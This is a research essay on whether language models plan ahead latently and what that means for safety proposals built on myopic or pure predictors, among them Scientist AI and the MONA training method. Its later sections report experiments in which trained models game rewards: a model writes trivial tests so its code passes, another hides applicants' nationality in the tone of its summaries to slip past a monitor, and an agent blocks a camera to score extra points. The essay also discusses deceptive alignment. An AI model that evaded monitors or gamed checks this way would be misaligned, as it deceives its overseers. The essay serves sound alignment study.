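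The 2025 study found that the network fails on large boards because the values that make up a route weaken as the route grows and fade before the two ends can meet. The training boards never required longer routes, so training did not push the network to learn stronger weights. Multiplying the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag boards up to 25 × 25. A factor of 1.4 sometimes helped on still larger boards, but it could also make the values chaotic and leave the network stuck on a wrong route.

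The network works on boards it has never encountered, so it has learned a general way of building routes, but the method's range depends on the training puzzles. The researchers found the same main components in four other networks trained from different starting weights. They still can't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another.

### Keeping track of the present

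A model that reads a chess game as a list of moves has to work out where the pieces are to predict legal next moves reliably. Jenner and colleagues cite work by Li, Nanda and their colleagues on Othello, and by Karvonen on chess, in which networks trained on sequences of moves learned to keep track of the current board. Leela doesn't need to do this because the board is its input.

These results show that a network can learn about something its training sequences only imply. They are not evidence of look-ahead, because the moves already made determine the current position. A model could track the board perfectly and predict only which moves are legal, without representing the opponent's reply.

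A probe that predicts a network's future moves doesn't by itself show that the network looks ahead, because the present often reveals the future. If a queen stands undefended next to an enemy rook, a probe that can read the position will probably predict the capture, even if the network hasn't computed any future move. Similarly, a probe that predicts the animal in a story may only be reading the setting. Bush and colleagues address this problem by comparing their probes with probes on the board itself. For Leela, the patching experiments indicate that the square of one particular later move has unusual influence on the move the network plays now.

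In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for planning in language models on Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle that sceptics have used as a benchmark. They first fine-tuned two open models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B (seven billion weights each), on the task. The models filled in missing steps of a plan, receiving the correct earlier steps as they went, rather than writing the whole plan unaided.

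Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues cite this work as evidence that language models predict future tokens on simple block-stacking tasks. Because of the extra training, it is weaker evidence about what ordinary pretraining produces. The correct earlier steps also leave the model less to plan, as they did in the path puzzles where networks learned to look up each point from the one before. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues criticize studies in this area more generally, saying that these studies often identify representations of the current state or of specific concepts instead of plans.

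### Learning to predict a planner

All of these networks learned from examples or rewards, but the training signals were very different.

| Network | What training rewards | Whether its outputs change what it has to deal with next in training |
|---|---|---|
| Leela's policy network | Predicting how a search program divides its effort among moves | No, because an earlier network's search had already produced the games |
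| Sokoban network | Solving puzzles quickly | Yes, because each move changes the board |
| Language model in pretraining | Predicting the next token of existing text | No, because teacher forcing supplies the true text |

Leela's policy network is closer to a language model than one might expect from a chess program. As Sandmann and colleagues explain, the search program visits some moves more often than others, according to how promising they look as it explores. Training then adjusts the policy network to predict the share of visits that each move received. If N(a) is the number of visits to move *a* and p(a) is the probability the network gives it, the loss is

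−Σₐ π(a) ln p(a), where π(a) = N(a) / Σ_b N(b).

This is the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train language models, except that the target is a set of shares instead of a single correct token.

Suppose the search visits a surprising knight sacrifice 600 times and a safe rook move 200 times, or 75% and 25% of the visits. A network that judges the moves without looking ahead might give the sacrifice 10% and the rook move 90%, for a loss of 1.75 nats. A network that works out that the sacrifice leads to checkmate might give them 70% and 30%, for a loss of 0.57 nats. The loss doesn't depend on whether the network wins games. But the search's choices depend on what happens several moves later, so the network predicts them better if it works that out too.

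Predicting a planner's moves can teach a network to look ahead, because the planner's next move depends on the moves it expects to follow. In Jenner and colleagues' experiments, the chess network Leela computes information about later moves to choose the next one, much as a person might when guessing the next move in a printed game. Leela is still prediction-myopic, meaning that its computation serves only its current prediction. It carries nothing over from one position to the next, so its calculations about later moves can't be pre-caching, which means preparing information for later predictions.

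Human text also contains the results of planning, such as a rhyme that a poet chose before writing the words that lead up to it. Next-token training on such text, or on chess games by strong players, therefore provides some of the incentive to look ahead that Leela's training provided.

Language models have a weaker and less consistent incentive to look ahead, though. Leela's training targets always come from a look-ahead search, whereas much human text involves little planning and can often be predicted well from ordinary associations between words. A language model also gets a lower loss by predicting mistakes where people make them. If only one beginner in ten finds a sacrifice, the best prediction for a beginner's game gives it a 10% probability, even if the model has worked out that it wins. The forgotten puzzles show that even Leela's training doesn't guarantee that look-ahead determines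 the answer. Sandmann and colleagues report that the training target would put almost all its weight on the solution in those puzzles, yet the network learned general preferences that outweigh the solution.

### What carries over to language models

The chess results show that a transformer no bigger than the smallest GPT-2 can learn to look ahead within a single pass, without a built-in search. The basic architecture therefore doesn't rule out latent planning in language models, which are often thousands of times larger. Jenner and colleagues caution that their results don't allow immediate conclusions about language models, and that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. A player who doesn't consider the opponent's reply in a tactical position soon loses, whereas a writer can usually recover from a poor choice of word.

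A language model also has to store its plans differently. In Leela, the square where a piece will land already has a hidden state, which the network can use to hold information about that move. A word that a language model hasn't written yet has no position, so any plan for it has to be stored at an existing one, such as the line break in Claude's couplet, and later positions have to retrieve it through attention. Researchers who study a new kind of text therefore have to search for the planning site, while Jenner and colleagues could start with a well-founded guess about where to look.

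The Sokoban network keeps a single set of hidden states and rewrites it at every step, so it can erase a failed route. A transformer that generates text does not change the hidden states at earlier positions. To revise a plan, it has to store the new version at a later position and give that version more weight than the old one. This may be one reason some studies have found more than one position that affects a rhyme, but no experiment has tested that explanation.

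Extra computation helps both game-playing networks and language models. The Sokoban network's thinking steps resemble the meaningless count from 1 to 300 that helped Claude Opus 4.5 answer maths problems without written reasoning. But the Sokoban network learned to get extra steps by walking in circles. A language model can't learn this in pretraining because it doesn't control the length of its training text.

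That difference comes from the training signal. The Sokoban network's actions determined its later positions and rewards, so training could favour an action purely because of what it led to. Leela's policy training and next-token pretraining do not work this way. Chatbots also trained with reinforcement learning on whole responses are closer to the Sokoban network in this respect, because each token they write affects the rest of the response and its reward.

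## Whether planning undermines the safety hopes placed in pure predictors

In pretraining, a language model predicts text that already exists, whereas the Sokoban network's moves change the board it receives next. Some proposals for safe AI rely on this difference. Others assume that training on one step at a time produces a system that does not take later steps into account. The planning experiments count against the second group of proposals much more than the first.

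### How the hope developed

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and other researchers warned that training could produce a network with a goal of its own, which might behave well until it could pursue that goal safely. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger considered short-sighted agents as a possible guard against this. Their main example is an agent that imitates a person. A far-sighted imitator might give the person a simple plan, because someone following a simple plan is easier to imitate later. A short-sighted imitator would try only to do what a person would do next, which is safe as long as the person is safe and the imitation is good.

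Language models then seemed to be a real example of a pure predictor. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus contrasted them with the kinds of AI that alignment researchers had imagined. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus simulators* recounts that those researchers worked before any powerful AI existed. One kind they imagined was the agent, which pursues a built-in goal, such as stopping global warming, without further human help. janus proposed the word "simulator" for any model trained to predict its data. Sampling repeatedly from such a model generates a text according to the probabilities it has learned. The text may contain a character with goals, but on this view the goals belong to the character, not the simulator.

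The 2023 paper *Conditioning Predictive Models* turned this view into a safety proposal, in which people would use a language model only to predict what data they would see under chosen conditions. The proposal depends on the network being a predictor and not a deceptive agent that predicts well. In *Making inner alignment as easy as possible*, a part of that work, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues called ensuring this the easiest inner alignment problem they knew of among approaches that might be both safe and competitive.

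Their main reason was that prediction is a simple goal. A network needs a good model of the world to predict text at all, and once it has one, "predict the next token" adds very little complexity. "Satisfy human preferences" adds much more, because the network has to represent those preferences. Training on that goal might therefore favour a network that has some simple long-term goal, works out what its overseers want, and pretends to want the same. A deceptive network has much less of a simplicity advantage when the training goal is prediction.

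Myopia was a secondary reason to hope that pure predictors would be safe. Hubinger and colleagues described pretraining as a highly myopic objective, at least on its face, because it doesn't directly reward optimising for anything over the long term. Training would have to take an extra step to give the network long-term goals. Pretraining also gives the network little incentive to learn about its own situation, which it would need to understand to deceive anyone. They expected this to change eventually, since a network that understands its situation can predict some texts better.

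The most developed current version of the hope that pure predictors will be safe is Scientist AI, a design for a predictor that has no goals and does not act. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025).

### What the planning experiments rule out

The evidence is clearest against cognitive myopia. Qwen3 models with 14 billion weights choose "an" because they already represent "accountant", and versions with only pretraining choose the article about as well. Claude plans over a longer distance when it picks the rhyme "rabbit" before writing the line that ends with it. These findings don't undermine Hubinger and colleagues' 2023 proposal, which already assumed that a model good at predicting people would need the mechanisms for long-term optimisation.

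Prediction myopia is harder to defend as a safety argument, because training rewards a network for preparing hidden states that help with later tokens, even if small models gained little from this on ordinary text. Giving each prediction its own loss therefore does not guarantee that the network optimizes only its current prediction.

This incentive operates only within a single training sequence, because the cross terms in the gradient connect positions within a sequence and never connect one sequence to another. Training rewards a network for working at token 50 on something it will need at token 400, but not for accepting a worse prediction in one text to gain something in a different text or after training has ended. A deceptive model would have to make the second kind of trade. The button in Xu and Hubinger's example offers such a trade between one episode and the next. Preparing for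 later tokens is more like spending effort within a single episode, so it isn't a mild form of deception.

### Why a good predictor gains nothing by steering

The experiments on rhymes and articles do not undermine consequence-blindness. An invented example shows why. Suppose an opening continues with A in 70% of the training texts and with B in 30%. The text after A is hard to predict, and a good model's average loss on it is 5 nats. The text after B is formulaic, and the average loss is only 1 nat. A model that steered towards easy text would favour B. The table compares an honest predictor with one that steers.

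| Probability given to A and B | Loss on the choice (nats) | Loss on the text that follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 0.61 | 3.80 | 4.41 |
| 10% and 90% | 1.64 | 3.80 | 5.44 |

The steering model loses about 1.03 nats on the choice and saves nothing afterwards. Teacher forcing gives both models A in 70% of the texts, whatever they predicted, so both pay 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8 nats for what follows. In general, if p(c) is the share of texts that continue with c, q(c) is the model's probability for c, and L(c) is the loss on the text after c, the expected loss is

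−Σ p(c) ln q(c) + Σ p(c) L(c), summing over the possible continuations c.

The model's probability q appears only in the first sum, which is lowest when q equals p.

Limited capacity complicates this slightly. A network might use so much capacity to prepare for the hard text after A that its probabilities drift to 65% and 35%, which would be a failure of prediction myopia. But training doesn't reward the drift itself, and 75% and 25% would serve just as well if they freed the same capacity.

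The argument depends on the training text being fixed. If developers scored the model on text it had written itself, the steering model's later loss would fall to 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 nats, and steering would reduce its total loss. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can come closer to that setup.

The couplet experiments can't show whether a model that plans backward is only predicting text or steering toward an outcome. Claude seems to have written "like a starving" to lead up to "rabbit", but an accurate predictor would also use a guess about the ending in this way. Poets choose early words to suit their endings, so if a line is heading for "rabbit", a phrase about starving becomes more likely. A predictor would use the planned word as evidence about the next word, whereas a model that steered would write the phrase in order to bring "rabbit" about. Both would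 write the same line, and both would change it if researchers removed "rabbit" from their hidden states.

An accurate predictor and a model that pursues a goal would differ where the most likely text isn't the most successful one. Suppose a model continues a book of poems by a child who misses half the rhymes. An accurate predictor would plan each rhyme, since it needs to work out what a rhyming line would look like, but would still miss about half of them. A model that aimed to rhyme would do so more often than the child.

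### A planned word and a lasting goal

A plan to end a line with "rabbit" is a goal of a kind, because the model represents an outcome and chooses words that fit it. But the goal comes from the text and stops mattering once the line is finished. The worry about deceptive alignment concerns goals that persist across contexts. For example, a model with the goal of making its users depend on it might pursue that goal while writing a poem, correcting a tax return or debugging a program, and would need different means in each case.

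Hanna and Ameisen provide the best evidence on whether planning is unified in this way. They found that Qwen3 models used one mechanism to choose "an" and another to rhyme, and they conclude that models learn to plan one task at a time and have no single planning circuit for all tasks.

A collection of separate habits is less worrying than a general planner, because a general planner could serve any goal. But the largest model the researchers traced had 14 billion weights, and they expect planning to become more reliable with scale. Their method also works backwards from a particular output token, so it could miss a hidden goal that influences many choices without determining any one word. They suggest tracing back from a broader behaviour, such as a refusal or a piece of advice, which has rarely been tried.

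Some researchers treat planning ability and goals as separate parts of agency. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances (the actions open to a system), each of which comes in degrees. Planning a rhyme is mostly a matter of intelligence, so a system could get better at it without becoming more goal-directed.

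*Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks* (2025) treats a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and a classifier trained to match its data as not goal-directed. In a discussion of the paper, one reader objected that this line is too easy to redraw, because someone could train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality, and it would become an agent as soon as people called its outputs "moves". Leela's policy network is nearly this system. It is trained only to predict how a search divides its visits among moves, yet it plays strong chess if someone plays the moves it rates highest.

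The objection shows that a description of the training task doesn't settle how a system will behave in use. But a system that preferred winning would still behave differently from an accurate predictor, and this difference can be tested for. In a game between beginners, for example, the system that preferred winning would play a sacrifice that the predictor rates as unlikely.

### Learning to plan by predicting planners

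Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be much harder than producing it, which is a reason to expect far more planning from better predictors. Anyone can multiply two primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model would have to factor the product to predict the primes. A person can invent a string of nonsense words in seconds, but predicting the last of them would take detailed knowledge of that person's mind. A person may also spend an hour on a rap verse that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token.

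Training a language model to predict human writing also rewards it for modeling the plans behind that writing. This incentive continues past human-level planning, because predicting a planner's mistakes requires more ability than making them.

In a later review of the post, one reader objected that Yudkowsky's arguments are about the training task and don't support his claim about the resulting network. The path puzzles support this objection, because next-token training rewarded look-ahead there and the networks still didn't learn it. The same reader thought the topic was losing relevance because developers now train models in many other ways. But Yudkowsky's argument depends only on better prediction continuing to require better models of what produced the text, so it can hold even if some networks fall short of the ideal. Defenders of the post read it this way.

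A model that can predict far-sighted people has machinery for far-sighted reasoning, even if it uses that machinery only to predict. Hubinger and colleagues worried that training might easily repurpose the machinery to pursue a goal of the model's own, especially when developers add reinforcement learning. The piecemeal planning in Qwen3 is mildly reassuring because it offers little general machinery to repurpose, but it isn't evidence about models that predict people much better.

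The same outcome can arise without repurposing if a network learns a goal that differs from the rewarded one but coincides with it during training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a well-known case in which a video-game agent was rewarded only for collecting a coin, which always lay at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. The agent had learned a goal that the reward never specified, so its designers couldn't infer that goal from the reward.

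A model trained on a myopic objective can likewise be non-myopic. Hubinger and colleagues gave an example involving a predictor. It needs some idea of where its data come from, and the simplest may be a very general one that considers every possible source. A sufficiently capable predictor of this kind could conclude that its inputs most likely come from a simulation and change its predictions accordingly. Training on ordinary text wouldn't correct the mistake if the belief didn't affect predictions on that text.

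These arguments are about what could happen. No experiment has found a purely pretrained language model with a far-sighted goal of its own, but the experiments on rhymes and articles weren't designed to find one.

### When the character has the goal

Even a predictor that doesn't choose its outputs for their consequences can write the words of someone who does. Suppose such a predictor continues a chain of emails in which an executive is hiding a fraud. An accurate continuation would conceal the fraud cleverly. The model isn't trying to make the fraud succeed, and it would write the auditor's emails just as readily. But if a program sends each email as the model writes it, the executive's emails help hide the fraud from real people.

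Latent planning matters most for pure predictors when they write scheming characters. A model that improvised every word would write a clumsy schemer, but one that can represent a later point while writing an earlier one can have a deceptive executive make a seemingly harmless remark in the first email that supports a lie in the fourth. This planning helps the model predict accurately, but it also makes the character more dangerous, and a monitor that reads only the text would not find the plan.

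Janus's distinction between the simulator and its characters therefore identifies where the goals are, but it doesn't make the output safe. Bengio and his colleagues consider this a danger of ordinary pretraining, since a model that learns to imitate human writing may also learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, cites an Anthropic finding that training on text about undesirable behaviour makes models more likely to behave that way.

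### Short-sighted systems that deceive anyway

In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger list ways an agent that doesn't care about the future could still have a reason to deceive. These doubts about myopia don't depend on how language models work.

The button discussed earlier gives an agent 1 point now and takes 10 from the agent in the next episode, so an agent that cares only about its own episode should ordinarily press it. It may refrain, however, if each agent in the series expects the others to reason as it does, because it then takes its own choice as a sign of what its predecessor chose. If all of them press, each gains 1 point and loses 10 from its predecessor's press, for a total of −9. If all of them refrain, each gets 0.

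Uncertainty can have the same effect. Suppose that pressing the button takes ten points from every agent after step 1,000, and that the agent doesn't know which step it has reached. If it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000, it expects to lose more than the one point it gains by pressing, so it refrains for the sake of its present reward. In the same way, deception might benefit a model that couldn't tell training from deployment, even if the model didn't care about the future.

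These cases require an agent that reasons carefully about its own situation, so they don't describe a small model choosing between "a" and "an". They still matter because the hope was meant to cover very capable systems. Xu and Hubinger suggested designing agents to make decisions in a limited way, without ever reasoning about copies of themselves or about which step they were at. One commenter thought this would probably be about as hard as aligning the agents in the first place.

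The most general problem is that myopia restricts when an agent's rewards arrive, not what it values. A perfectly short-sighted agent could value leaving the button alone, and it would then behave exactly like a deceiver. Xu and Hubinger pointed out that any sequence of actions fits some short-sighted goal, so knowing that a system is myopic can never be enough to show that it's safe. They didn't expect the extreme cases to matter much in practice.

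Myopia isn't necessary for honesty either. Leela looks several moves ahead without deceiving anyone, and a model that plans a rhyme is no closer to scheming than one that doesn't. Myopia was therefore a poor test for deception even before researchers found planning in language models. The useful part of the hope was narrower, that training gives a pure predictor no reason to influence the world.

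### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Scientist AI is built around that narrower claim. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the formal argument for Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor, which receives a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Training pushes these probabilities towards those that follow, by the rules of probability, from a fixed data set and a set of starting assumptions.

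The design permits planning. The Predictor may work out what a schemer will do next, and it may forecast the effects of its own answers. But Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that favours a Predictor because of the effects of its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on results, as well as subtler feedback such as choosing between saved versions of the Predictor by how well their forecasts turned out after release. Developers may add later events to the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary records. The argument doesn't rely on cognitive or prediction myopia, so the evidence of latent planning doesn't weaken it.

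To deal with the problem of characters, a separate step rewrites ordinary text before training. "Red is the best colour" becomes a record that a particular author wrote those words. The Predictor then has to explain why people write what they do, and one possible explanation is that what they wrote is true. Users can ask it about the facts directly, instead of asking what a person would say. The paper specifies what this step must achieve but gives no algorithm.

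Such a system could steer outcomes even if its forecasts were all accurate, as one of the paper's examples shows. A number goes up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor first publishes the chance that it will go up. Any published chance between 25% and 75% becomes the real chance. The Predictor could therefore hold the number near 10 by publishing 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above, and every forecast would be accurate.

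Bengio and colleagues exclude this with a condition they call consequence-invariance. Roughly, the Predictor must treat futures alike if its starting assumptions give it no reason to distinguish them. In the example, any pull towards 10 would have to come with an equal pull towards −10. The condition doesn't exclude a pull towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Real predictors will also violate the condition because their errors are uneven, so the paper requires it of the training process, not the finished Predictor.

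The central theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm beyond a set threshold even with a safety filter in place. It has the form

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues define R by sorting untrained, randomly initialised predictors into groups with similar loss and taking the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 10,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 100,000. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, such as underestimating the same danger in answer after answer, and few predictors would make exactly those errors by chance. They argue that C is modest because nothing in training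 favours dangerous predictors.

If C exists, the proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends entirely on the two estimates. In these terms, deceptive alignment is the claim that C could be enormous. If a simple long-term goal happened to be an easy way to get a low loss, training would favour dangerous predictors without rewarding them for the consequences of their predictions. Bengio and colleagues allow for accidental concentration of this kind and argue that it should stay limited, but they don't measure it. They argue that a goal hidden inside the network would have to show up either in the explanations the system writes or in a pattern of errors that raises the loss.

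The theorem also does not cover misuse, mistakes caused by too little data, or the safety of agents built on the Predictor. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and proposes experiments to test those assumptions. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* doubts that the method would work, for practical and theoretical reasons, and expects a successful version to have the same kind of alignment failures as agentic AI.

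Demand for agents is another obstacle. In an interview with Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio acknowledged that he had concentrated on predictors without hidden goals, while people want agents that have goals. In the short term, he wants to use a non-agentic predictor to better monitor the agents that companies already run.

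## What reinforcement learning and model-written training text change

The argument that a predictor has no reason to steer assumes that it learns only from text it did not help produce. This is rarely true of the models people now use. After pretraining, developers train chatbots and agents by reinforcement learning on the models' own answers, and pretraining text increasingly includes the output of earlier models.

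### How a reward reaches earlier tokens

Instruction tuning on example responses changes little in this respect. The model still predicts fixed text with teacher forcing, so favouring one continuation does not make later tokens easier to predict.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole answer by sampling, and then a program or a second network scores it. The program might check whether a piece of code works, and the second network might estimate how much people would like the reply. In the simplest version, training moves the weights in the direction

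R × Σₜ ∇ ln q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token the model wrote at position *t*, q is the probability it gave that token, and R is the answer's score minus the average score. If R is positive, every token in the answer becomes more likely in the same situation. In a 500-token solution that ends with the right number, the first word gets as much credit as the number.

Over many answers, the credit for irrelevant tokens averages out because they appear equally often in good and bad answers. A token becomes more likely if answers containing it tend to be good. Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning therefore favours tokens for what they lead to.

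In the earlier example, an opening continues with A in 70% of texts and with B in 30%. Under teacher forcing, a model that favoured B did not lower its loss on the text that followed. Now suppose the model writes the continuation itself and receives a reward of 1 each time it reaches the end of B, and nothing for A.

| Probability given to A and B | Loss on the choice in pretraining (nats) | Average reward in reinforcement learning |
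|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 10% and 90% | 1.64 | 0.90 |

The average reward is Σ q(c) R(c), summed over the continuations c, where q(c) is the model's probability of producing c and R(c) is the reward for c. In pretraining, the loss on the later text was weighted by p, each continuation's share of the data, which the model couldn't change. In reinforcement learning, the model can change the weights q, so raising the probability of B raises the average reward, even if the reward comes hundreds of tokens later.

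Training on reward alone would push the probability of B towards 100%, but developers often add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. If the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, the best compromise makes q(c) proportional to p(c) × e^(R(c)/β). With β = 1, B rises from 30% to 54%, and with β = 0.5 it rises to 76%. Both figures combine a forecast with a preference for what earns reward, so neither is a forecast of how often B occurs in any collection of human text.

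This removes the reason to expect the network to be blind to consequences, but it doesn't show that the trained network looks ahead. A network could learn to write B after this opening as a habit, without representing the end of the text or the reward. It has to look ahead only when the better choice varies from case to case and no simple cue reveals it. The Sokoban network was in that situation because each board required a new route.

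Reinforcement learning also credits a model's choices only for their effects on what is scored. If people rate a chatbot's replies one at a time, the model can have an incentive to influence the rest of a reply but none to influence the rest of the conversation. When developers score the result of a task that takes hundreds of steps, even the first step gets credit for that result.

### When models write the training text

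Text written by an older model is fixed while a new model trains on it, so the new model's predictions can't change it. But the older model's reinforcement learning can still affect the new model through that text. Suppose that reinforcement learning raised the older model's rate of writing B from 30% to 90%, and that its output makes up half of the relevant text in the new model's pretraining data. If B appears 30% of the time in the other half, its overall share is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 90% = 60%. A new model trained only to predict this text correctly gives B a probability of 60%. It has inherited half of the shift that the reward produced, without receiving any reward itself.

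Selecting the text has a faster effect. Developers can have a model write many answers, keep the ones that score well, and train the model on those by ordinary next-token prediction. If the model writes 70 texts with A and 30 with B, and developers keep only those with B, the next round teaches it to write B every time. The loss function is the same as in pretraining, but the developers chose the text for its results, so whether a model counts as a pure predictor also depends on where its training text came from.

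When a model trains on its own unselected text, nothing corrects its predictions. If it gives a continuation B a probability of 30%, about 30% of its samples contain B, and if it gives B 90%, about 90% do. Either forecast is accurate, so there is no single right answer, and the result depends on where the model started and on chance.

A capable model might also infer from a text that a model wrote it, and adjust its predictions. Some people who work with large pretrained models report that the models come to write as though they knew they were language models. Others doubt that this happens without prompting, and have asked for examples. If it does happen, the correct prediction of the next word depends partly on what the model itself is about to write. The usual argument for consequence-blindness doesn't cover that case, because it applies only to text that is independent of the model.

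### Comparing pretrained and tuned models

If training on whole answers increases latent planning, tuned models should show more of it than the pretrained models they came from. Three of the studies of open models compared the two. Instruction-tuned models have usually been trained with both example responses and some reinforcement learning, so any difference can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

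Maar and colleagues tested a pretrained and a tuned version of every model except Qwen3 32B. Steering towards a new rhyme generally changed the probabilities of mid-line words more in the tuned versions, which also rhymed more reliably. Steering also affected the tuned versions more when a question had two equally good answers. The researchers suggest that typical post-training may boost planning.

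A simpler explanation is that the tuned models were better at the task. All the rhyming measures in the study rose and fell together, so a model that rhymes more often also scores higher on planning. A pretrained model given one line of verse may not treat it as the first half of a couplet, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that it can't prepare a rhyme.

Nainani and colleagues had expected post-training with goal-oriented objectives to strengthen planning. They gave the pretrained and tuned versions of Gemma a set of programming problems, one of which was to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. Before writing the first line of code, the tuned model had features active for the word "sort", and it sorted the digits. The pretrained model had features active for "max", never sorted the digits and got the problem wrong. When the researchers suppressed the "sort" features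 in the tuned model, it failed in the same way.

Both versions seem to have prepared for a later word, but the pretrained one prepared for the wrong word. This supports the researchers' view that tuning mainly improves a model's choice among plans. However, they used an existing feature-finding tool trained on the pretrained version, which may affect the comparison.

Hanna and Ameisen give a reason to expect a larger effect from reinforcement learning in particular. In pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" incurs a loss on the article, but the training text still supplies "an", so the mistake doesn't make the noun harder to predict. When the model generates its own text, the mistake stays, and the model must either write "a accountant" or switch to a different noun. Either choice can lower the score of the whole answer, so reinforcement learning may put more pressure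 on models to plan.

They didn't test this conjecture, and their comparison of pretrained and tuned Qwen3 models doesn't clearly support it, since the pretrained ones chose "an" slightly more reliably. Stronger pressure also doesn't guarantee that a network learns the skill. In the path puzzle that networks failed to learn through next-token training, the first point on the path would decide the entire reward under reinforcement learning, instead of contributing one token's loss among several. But a network that had learned only part of the chain back from the goal would still do no better than chance, so it would have no partial success to build on.

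Reinforcement learning might reduce the need for latent planning in some tasks. A model that can reason in writing before it answers can put its plan in the text and read it back, and training rewards a higher score whether the planning is latent or written.

### Giving credit for one step at a time

Some researchers have tried to restore a form of myopia. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a training method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It addresses reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. They focused on hacks that take several steps, none of which would have earned the reward alone. Overseers find such strategies hard to spot, and an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one.

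Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action at step *i* that maximises

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces the whole sum with rᵢ + Aᵢ. The approval Aᵢ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action is likely to be for the rest of the task, which the overseer makes without seeing what happens next. The agent still learns to do things that pay off later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would.

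A step here is a unit such as one turn of dialogue, not a token, so every token in a turn still gets credit for the turn's reward. The method removes the incentive to influence later steps. It does not limit what the model computes in its hidden states, so it imposes neither cognitive myopia nor prediction myopia. In a formal analysis, Farquhar and colleagues showed that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. A MONA agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about a single action.

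They compared the two methods in three environments, giving both the same rewards. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem well. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

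In the second environment, the model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten version.

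The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. It presented a Welsh teacher's finances favourably although her income was barely above her expenses, but for an English applicant with identical figures, it emphasised how little money she had left. When the researchers changed only the applicant's nationality and still counted the same decision as correct, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed. The MONA model's score was about the best possible without nationality.

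The monitor had little effect. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its signal, so it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid the information in the tone. They think this is because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third environment was a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the agent is meant to deliver one box. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then deliver both. If delivering one box took 10 steps and blocking the camera to deliver both took 30, the two routes would earn 0.90 and 1.70 points. An agent that plans over the whole game therefore learns to block the camera. The MONA agent got no credit for the later points that blocking the camera would make possible,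 and it delivered one box as intended.

In one variant of the loan task, approval depended on the result after a frozen copy of the model finished the task. The hack came back, because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy. Approval has to reflect whether a plan looks good to the overseer, since basing it on actual results brings back the incentive that the method is meant to remove.

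### What the restriction costs

A MONA agent will almost by definition earn less of the measured reward than an ordinary one. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players at first took for a blunder. An overseer would have had no reason to approve of that move, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. MONA therefore keeps out excellent strategies that people don't understand along with harmful ones. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems, where they consider the danger still limited, and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

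The method also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming environment, the model could write code that checks for each expected input and returns the stored answer. The method stops reinforcement learning from rewarding hacks that take several steps, but a model that had acquired a goal in some other way might still carry one out.

Much depends on whether developers can build a good overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) returned to the grid environment. Using the data Farquhar and colleagues released, it confirmed reward-hacking rates of 91.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 0% for MONA with ideal approval. It then replaced the ideal approval with approval from a trained model. In short pilot runs, the best of these agents never hacked the reward, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with ideal approval.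 Most of its apparent safety came from failing to do the task. The paper attributes this to insufficient optimization, so longer training might help.

### Agents that pursue a goal over many steps

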